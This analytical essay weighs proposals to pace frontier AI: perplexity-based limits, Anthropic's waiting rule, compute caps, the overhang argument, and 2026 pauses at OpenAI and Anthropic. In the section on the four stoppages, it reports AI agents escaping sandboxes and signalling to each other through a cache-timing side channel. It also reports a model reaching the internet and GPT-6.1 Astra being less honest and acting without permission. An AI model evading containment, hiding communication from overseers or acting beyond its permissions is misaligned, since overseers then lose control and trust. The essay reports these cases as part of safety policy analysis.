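To calculate perplexity, take a test text of four tokens and suppose that a model gave the true tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.01. With four tokens, perplexity is one divided by the fourth root of that product:

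1 ÷ 0.01^(1/4) ≈ 3.16

On average, the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens. If a better model gave 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the product would be 0.04 and the perplexity 2.24. OpenAI publishes the natural logarithm of this number, which would be 1.15 for the weaker model and 0.80 for the better one. Its published scores look like this, with perplexity worked out from the logarithm:

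| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model of 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| The next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Not yet known |

These scores measure how well the models predict a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, rather than English. Each difference in score came with abilities that earlier models lacked, though the differences look tiny.

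Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for a limit. It falls when a laboratory finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more chips, so the limit would cover efficiency gains. A laboratory could also forecast perplexity before a large run to see whether the run would cross the limit.

Comparing models from different laboratories is harder because the laboratories split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte line of code equally well, each with a total error of 20 on the logarithmic scale. The model that splits the line into 25 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 20 scores 1.00 and looks much worse. Dividing the error by the number of bytes fixes this, since both models then score 0.20.

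Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested a version of that fix. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that he also published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokens. Other laboratories would need a shared test set, and a company that had trained on similar code would score better without having a more intelligent model.

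Perplexity also misses most of the progress made after pre-training. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time, reinforcement learning turned chatbots into systems that could reason through long problems. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of this progress, and a laboratory that reached the limit could spend its compute on later training instead. Pachocki concedes this weakness, and he and his colleagues want to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would have to capture a large share of the progress.

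Pachocki also admits that nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.6, the same step removes about 38 percent. Equal drops in the score may therefore mean very different gains in ability, especially near the floor. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which score, so setting the first limit at, say, 0.70 would be largely a guess.

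Perplexity also lacks a useful human benchmark, which Altman and Brockman need because they want to limit AI relative to people. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next token for years, but we can infer little from that about whether they are beyond human control.

The two did not propose a figure for the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Pachocki's example of a milestone for going past the limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters observed that he did not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

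### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei published his proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. It would restrict how soon a model may help build the next one, but not how capable a model becomes. InfoCom reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the legal wait, and that Anthropic exempts safety research from its own. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

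The comparison is fairly good, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build with help from the one before. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12 percent, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75 percent, to 210 days. Now suppose automation cuts the building time to 20 days. The cycle becomes 34 days with the 14-day wait and 110 days with the 90-day wait, which is more than five times as long as with no wait. However fast the research gets, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is not much of a limit.

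The rule has little effect while progress is slow, but the longer version has a strong effect if progress accelerates sharply. The rule doesn't limit the size of each step, and older models can keep helping during the wait. The exemption is another weak point, because an AI tool that finds mistakes in training code could serve safety research and capability research equally well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is which.

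| When and who | What they would limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023, OpenAI | Growth of compute for creating models | None |
| May 2023, OpenAI | Growth of capability per year | None |
| July 2026, laboratory employees | Pace of automated AI development | None |
| September 2026, Pachocki | Scaling at maximum speed | None |
| 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people, gauged partly by perplexity | None |
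| 30 November 2026, Amodei | How soon a new model may help build its successor | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed in law |

Most of these changes had good reasons, since compute had become a worse guide to capability and automated research had become a more urgent danger. But each change meant that nobody ever had to decide how fast the previous quantity should be allowed to grow.

### Spending and releases

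In February 2026 OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a source quoted in The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). That averages $120 billion a year over five years, about nine times the company's 2025 revenue.

The plan did not break the 2023 statement, which set no rate and covered only compute for creating models. Much of the money may go on serving customers, though chips bought for that purpose can usually train models too. The plan suggests that OpenAI did not expect to agree to a tight limit soon, and spending on this scale would make a later limit harder to accept. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power it assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. The increase for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, according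 to The Next Web. A limit on one kind of model may therefore shift computing power to other models more than it reduces the total.

The laboratories also kept releasing models. Pachocki's essay came out three days after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Some Google employees had signed the July letter, and the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

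These releases prove less than critics tend to claim. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei's essay appeared, and he had asked for slower progress, not an end to new products. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing is more revealing. In it, thezvi reports, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write prospectuses defensively because investors can sue over misleading ones. The statement matters for the same reason, since Anthropic had to be precise about its commitments and denied that the call was one.

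Anthropic then slowed some of its work, as it had told investors in October it would. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed that the company had chosen to postpone pre-training a new model by more than a month. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they cannot verify the length of the delay. The share price also does not show whether investors thought the delay expensive. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that evening, which forced some funds to buy.

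### An admission, an offer or a lobbying position

A public statement is good evidence of what a company was willing to say at the time, weaker evidence of what it believed, and weaker still of what it will do. It is better evidence when making it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's competitors could learn where it stood from the perplexity scores it published, for example, but almost nothing from its general calls for limits.

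The signatories of the open letter treated the 2023 passage as a binding admission, in which OpenAI had named its own condition and had to act once that condition held. That overstates what OpenAI wrote, which was only that an agreement might become important. But having written "at some point", OpenAI owes people an answer when they ask whether that point has arrived, and since September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has more or less said that it has. His line about withholding scaling unilaterally is the best evidence for the signatories' view. If OpenAI means it, it will state in advance what would make it stop, and will stop when that happens even if a rival is about to overtake it.

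The texts fit better with a conditional offer, in which each laboratory would slow down if the others did. The 2023 clause calls for the most advanced efforts "to agree". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same position in July, when the leading developers were coming to think that a slowdown might be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals worked to comparable standards.

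A laboratory's offer to limit growth if its rivals do the same can be sincere and still never take effect. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, because one of them never would. The way to test an offer is to try to accept it, and a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September did roughly that. It called on all the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. At the end of November OpenAI was still calling for shared standards, so the laboratories had evidently not agreed on a common limit. An agreement among competitors to restrict what they build might also break antitrust law, which gives them a legitimate reason to want a government involved. A serious laboratory could still publish the limit it would accept, the rivals that must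 join, and the inspections it would allow. If it then refused a deal on those terms, its offer would look like an excuse.

Others see *an attempt to shape regulation*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the familiar charge that such rules protect incumbents. Some details of the proposals count against this charge. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed and would keep existing liability law. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a single weak national standard and immunity for anyone who met it.

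The choice of measure could still be self-serving. A perplexity limit would first restrict the laboratory that is best at pre-training. The proposal would be strong evidence of OpenAI's sincerity if OpenAI is that laboratory, but if a rival is ahead, it would halt the rival's progress and let OpenAI catch up. Lobbying records would also help in judging a company's sincerity, particularly any amendments it asks for in private after praising a bill in public.

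These motives can coexist, and probably do. A person can fear a technology, be unwilling to slow down alone, and want the law to suit his company. On the evidence so far, the conditional offer explains the most, because the laboratories have asked for common limits much more often than they have set definite ones for themselves, with Anthropic's 14-day wait a small exception.

Anthropic has not published perplexity scores, and thezvi thinks securities law may have made it risky to do so before the company's post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December. If Anthropic publishes comparable scores after that, outsiders can see whose models OpenAI's proposed limit would stop first.

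## How much time a limit on computing power would buy

None of the laboratories has said how fast training compute should be allowed to grow, but the time gained by limiting growth to a given rate is fairly easy to calculate.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more calculations, so its yearly growth is the product of two factors. Call the yearly growth in training compute h, since most of it comes from more and better hardware, and call the yearly gain from algorithms a. If h is 5 and a is 3, effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year. The time T, in years, that it takes to grow by a factor F is

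T = ln F ÷ ln(h × a)

For example, a gain of F = 1,000 is slightly less than the rise in training compute alone from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.91) by that of 15 (2.71) shows that this gain takes about 2.6 years. The table compares this with the time needed under a cap that lets training compute only double each year, and under a complete freeze.

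| Years to a thousandfold gain | No cap (h = 5) | Capped at doubling (h = 2) | Frozen (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

A freeze adds about 3.7 years in the first row but only 1.8 in the second, because a cap limits growth in compute (h) but not improvement in algorithms (a). Progress takes the same time whether compute is frozen and algorithms improve sixfold or compute doubles and algorithms improve threefold, since the product of h and a is 6 in both cases.

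The time gained also depends on how much effective compute a dangerous ability requires. If it requires only ten times today's level, every figure in the table falls to a third of its value, and a freeze gains about 15 months even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress.

### How fast computing power is growing

The value of 5 for h comes from *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The report finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Laboratories achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

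The trend is less certain for the newest models. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch AI researcher remarks in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The value of h may therefore already be below 5.

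Growth in the top laboratories' computing power may well slow further without any law. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5 times a year, while OpenAI's own computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that within a few years the top laboratories' growth may be tied more closely to total chip production. Money could also run short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, and warns that companies may cut back sharply if the revenue doesn't follow.

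Suppose h, the factor by which computing power grows each year, drops to 2.5 for these reasons while algorithms improve threefold a year. The thousandfold gain then takes 3.4 years without a cap, and limiting computing power to doubling each year adds about five months. If h were 5, the same cap would add about sixteen months. A cap therefore adds the most delay when growth is fast, which is also when companies have the most to lose by accepting one.

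### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure for algorithms comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The sixfold figure is newer and covers more of the training process. To get it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ in compute, so the comparison reveals how much compute alone is worth. Each time compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7), capability rose by 0.168 points on average. Among frontier models, meanwhile, the capability that a fixed amount of compute could produce rose by 0.297 points a year. Dividing one by the other converts the yearly gain into a saving in compute:

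exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this estimate is 1× to 50×. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate rose to 9×.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of its governance team, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach each of a series of test scores fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. At 20× a year, a thousandfold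 gain takes 1.5 years without a cap and 2.3 years with a complete freeze, so the freeze delays it by only ten months.

But 20 is not quite the right number to put in the formula, because Scher measured catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Followers can train on the output of the leader's model (distillation), and they know that the goal is reachable. Pushing the frontier forward with the same compute may be slower.

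A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also objected that the result was driven by inefficient models such as Grok 3, which later developers could easily improve on. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still suspected that developers tune newer models to do well on tests, which would inflate the estimate, but made a forecast for the next year that works out at about 13×. That is close to Scher's median, and both are well above the old figure of 3×.

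Catch-up is the right measure for a different kind of limit, a fixed ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a law bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep the same abilities out of reach, legislators would have to divide the ceiling by the catch-up rate every year. At 3× a year, the ceiling after three years is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20×, it is 1.25 × 10²² FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. So many people could afford a run of that size that inspectors couldn't watch them all. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, concludes that holding progress back for more than a few months would probably mean restricting some AI research as well.

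The erosion would probably be slower under a real ban than these figures imply, because smaller models now catch up partly through distillation from larger ones, which nobody would be allowed to train.

### What a cap does to the algorithms

The quantities h and a are related, although the calculation so far has treated them as independent. Researchers need computing power to test whether a new algorithm works, and some algorithms help only in large models.

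The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the best example of the second point. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared it with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old inventions bringing larger gains as companies scale up, and a freeze on compute would stop that part of algorithmic progress too. The experiment used tiny models by current standards, so the size of the effect at the frontier is a guess. Better training data also accounts for much of the measured progress, and laboratories could presumably keep improving their data under a freeze. After weighing all this, the researcher estimates that the compute needed for a given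 capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×.

Experiments use most of the computing power that laboratories devote to research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

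The effect of a cap therefore depends heavily on what it covers. A cap on single training runs doesn't limit that 90 percent, and a laboratory can add to it whatever computing power it saves on the final run. A cap on a company's total computing power does limit the experiments, though the company can offset some of the loss by serving fewer customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving its products, so in principle it could have doubled its research computing power without buying more chips.

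How much a shortage of experiments would slow the research depends on whether researchers can make up for it, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. To find out, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted their spending heavily towards computing.

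In the first model, researchers and compute could substitute for each other. When researchers' pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rose by about 2.6 percent. This suggests that a laboratory with capped computing power could make up much of the loss with more or better researchers, including AI ones.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which take more computing power as the models grow. The estimate is then about zero, meaning that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportion, and extra researchers are of no use without extra experiments. In this case, a cap on total computing power would severely slow progress in algorithms.

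In the second model, a badly drawn cap on single runs could make algorithms improve faster instead of slowing their progress. If the largest permitted run stays the same size while a laboratory's research compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the number of full-size experiments it can run grows at the same rate. Without the cap, training bigger models would use up much of the added compute.

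The data are too limited to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and so little information about research compute that they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Older evidence points to a mild effect. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research with a formula in which output rises with computing power to the power 0.2 and with labour to the power 0.8. Suppose a freeze holds research compute steady in a year when it would otherwise have quadrupled. Output is then lower by

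1 − 4^(−0.2) ≈ 24 percent

If the yearly rate of algorithmic progress fell by the same proportion and stayed there, a threefold yearly gain would become about 2.3-fold, and the thousandfold gain under a freeze would take 8.3 years instead of 6.3. But for most of those five decades nobody trained anything like a modern language model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review which found that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. This suggests that the true effect is stronger. A cap on total computing power would probably delay progress by more than the simple formula implies, though nobody can say how much more. A cap on single runs could delay it by less.

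### The compute overhang argument

Opponents of a pause often reply that it would only postpone the danger and then deliver it all at once. A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The argument needs four premises:

1. Companies keep buying chips while the pause lasts.
2. Researchers keep improving algorithms.
3. When the pause ends, laboratories can put all of this into one training run almost immediately.
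4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same rise spread over several years, because nobody gets to study the models in between.

If hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the computing power in use could jump by a factor of 2.5² = 6.25 when a two-year pause ends. The 2.5 figure is for sales of new chips, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock eventually grows about as fast. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would add a factor of 9, making the jump in effective compute about 56-fold. If they improve sixfold a year, the jump is 225-fold.

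At the usual pace of 15× a year, a 56-fold gain takes about eighteen months. The laboratories would therefore make eighteen months of progress in a single step, and the two-year pause would leave them only six months behind where they would have been. If they kept increasing the share of the world's chips devoted to their biggest runs, their training compute could jump 25-fold, and the pause would cause no lasting delay. The world would still have had two years without more capable models, and those years would not necessarily be wasted.

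The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a government that can impose a pause can also decide how it ends. It could let the largest permitted run double every three months, for instance, and laboratories would then need about eight months to use the full sixfold stock of hardware. The first run would have to be smaller than the last one before the pause, because if algorithms have improved ninefold, a run with a ninth of the old compute matches the old effective compute. A voluntary pause that expires on a set date does not limit how fast runs can grow afterward.

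The first premise may fail because a company that cannot train a bigger model during a pause has less reason to buy chips for one. If growth dropped to 1.5 times a year, it would compound to a factor of 2.25 over two years rather than 6.25. I would not rely heavily on this, since companies also need chips to serve customers, and the same chips can often train models later. A pause that covered only training might even encourage laboratories to compete by running their existing models for longer on each problem, which takes more chips.

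Limits can also cover the hardware directly. Barnett describes a regime that bans training runs above a threshold, moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and tracks new chips from the factory so that only those centres receive them. Monitors would check that nobody uses the chips for a banned run. The stock of chips could keep growing, but its owners could not use it for a sudden jump without permission. Restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable would weaken the second premise too. Barnett admits that this part would be hard to enforce, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be very intrusive, and much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

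### Capping the speed at which AI runs

Barnett would let people run existing models, as long as those models were not catastrophically dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the strictest limits on computing power itself, covering both training and running models. Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while still allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties.

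Under Aguirre's plan, developers would first measure and report, by a common standard, all the computing power they used to train and run a model. Governments would then set hard legal caps on both. The training cap is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the cap on operation to keep it from working too fast. Security features built into AI chips, similar to those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

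A cap on operation fills a gap that a training cap leaves. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Some invented numbers show how such a cap would work. A model with 200 billion parameters needs roughly 4 × 10¹¹ calculations to produce a token. If the law allowed a system 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the model could produce

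10¹⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 25,000 tokens per second

A person talks at about three tokens a second, so this equals more than 8,000 people talking at once. A cap meant to keep AI near human speed would have to be far lower. The law would also have to define what counts as one system, or a company could split a project among a hundred systems that each stayed under the limit.

Better algorithms would weaken this cap as well. A model a tenth of the size with the same ability could produce ten times as many tokens within the same limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. At that rate, regulators would have to lower the cap by more than 40 percent a year to keep the amount of work constant.

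If the caps were permanent, laboratories would have no scheduled date for releasing stored-up computing power. In the formula, a permanent training cap works like a freeze once laboratories reach it. But security features in new chips would not affect the millions of chips that companies have already bought, which Barnett expects to be considerably harder to track than new ones.

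## What happens when one laboratory or one country slows down

A limit on computing power binds only the companies and countries that accept it. The usual argument against going first is that if a careful developer slowed down, a less careful competitor would take the lead, so the danger to everyone else would not fall. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei relied on it again in November, when he called a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

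### What has to be true

The premise holds only under certain conditions:

- *The lead is small.* A developer that is eight months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead.
- *Rivals keep going at the same speed.* They must want to, and they must be able to. A rival that progresses by copying the leader may slow down whether it wants to or not.
- *Rivals are less careful.* If they take the same precautions, it matters much less who comes first.

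Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose that the first developer to reach some dangerous level of capability has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is the careful one, and a 20 percent chance if it is the careless one. The careful developer is sure to come first at full speed. By slowing down it could halve its own figure to 5 percent, but it would then run a chance s of being overtaken. The total risk would be

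(1 − s) × 5% + s × 20%

This is below the original 10 percent as long as s is less than one in three. If the careless developer's figure were 50 percent, slowing down would be worthwhile only if s were below one in nine. If it were 12 percent, s could be as high as about 71 percent.

The premise is therefore weakest among companies that are about equally careful. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between C and C+, and gave failing grades to xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The grades partly measure disclosure, but they suggest that the careless rival need not be foreign.

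The formula also assumes that the risk comes only from the first company to build such a system. If each company that builds one adds its own risk, a careful developer that slows down reduces its share whatever the others do, and the total risk falls, though perhaps not by much.

Amodei thinks competition can also make rivals more careful. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own hiring experience. If he is right, though, companies should become more similar in how careful they are over time, and letting a rival go first should do less harm.

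### Four stoppages in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped something in the second half of 2026, which gives the premise a rough test.

| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; many Astra workloads | Smaller runs and tests, other research, products | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | "Great cost", with no total; $4 million to $15 million of computing for the investigation |
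| OpenAI, September | A research model got online through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | A lot of computing power for security tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | It was less honest than its predecessor and acted without permission | The public release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No new date | Lost sales, with no figure |
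| Anthropic, November | No incident; a stricter standard for the next generation | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller research runs, releases of finished models | At least six weeks | Staff moved from capability work; lost time |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several overlapping pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. The largest run restarted only after new security requirements were in place, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs in September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first public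 case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The pause is hard to see in OpenAI's research activity. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, when the largest run was still on hold. Researchers may have run smaller experiments instead, and AI agents were making experiments easier to run anyway. The investigation cost at most about 3 percent of the $500 million that a frontier training run costs, according to estimates from experts who spoke to Fortune. The delay probably cost more, but OpenAI has not put a figure on it.

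The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the September pause began. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives a consistent start date of 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which must be an error, since the pause would then have lasted about a month.

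OpenAI used the time to attack its own systems. It had left a few connections open for jobs such as logging and authentication, and its AI agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped their sandboxes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that they also found a way to signal to one another by changing which data a processor kept in its cache and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI fixed these faults and now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of web pages.

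Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such isolation was worth the burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his argument that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. OpenAI's stored web avoids some of that trouble. OpenAI was also not acting alone, since Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. The two rivals accepted a similar inconvenience without any public agreement. This may be the imitation that Amodei hopes for, but both companies' models had broken into outside systems, so each company had enough reason to act on its own.

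OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about slowing development, because the company had already trained the model and learned what it could from the training. The decision does show that OpenAI was willing to give up sales of a finished product.

Anthropic's delay is the best test of the four because no accident forced it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the delay is half of such a lead. The transfer of staff could set Anthropic back more than the delay. Dozens of engineers have left reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference for safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

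### What the rivals did

On 12 September the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay on pacing at ten in the morning, and that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

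However, their companies did not pause together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the month Anthropic had originally planned to start its next pre-training run. Neither company publicly matched its rival's pause.

This is not good evidence for the premise, because Anthropic announced its delay only after the last of the Gemini models was out, so Google could not have been responding to it. The premise also predicts that a rival will speed up its training, and outsiders cannot see whether that happened.

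Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, and two of those followed security failures that it had to repair for its own sake. American laboratories are usually a few months apart, and none of the halts to training lasted that long. The halts suggest that a company can stop for a few weeks without losing its position, but a six-month stop could turn out very differently. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that no company would really slow down, since each wants the others to do it. Anthropic's delay is evidence against his prediction, but it has lasted only six weeks so far.

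### If the United States slows and China does not

The argument about China is more serious because the difference in care may be greater and American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

In December ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of how much of that lead a slowdown would use up. It starts from the premise that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It calls this learning *drafting*, after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. A follower can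 also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets.

The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank. It estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which, based on past trends, amounts to a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

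*Limits on inputs.* In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States restricts what its laboratories can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before, so losing a large share of it costs less time than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so on the institute's figures each doubling is worth

13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

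| Computing power US laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16× | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8× | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4× | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |

This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would reduce the lead by a good part but not eliminate it. The figures in the last column hold only if drafting wins back a constant *share* of the lead. If it won back a constant 6.5 months instead, the lead in the bottom row would be zero. A constant share seems more plausible, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, but nobody has tested this.

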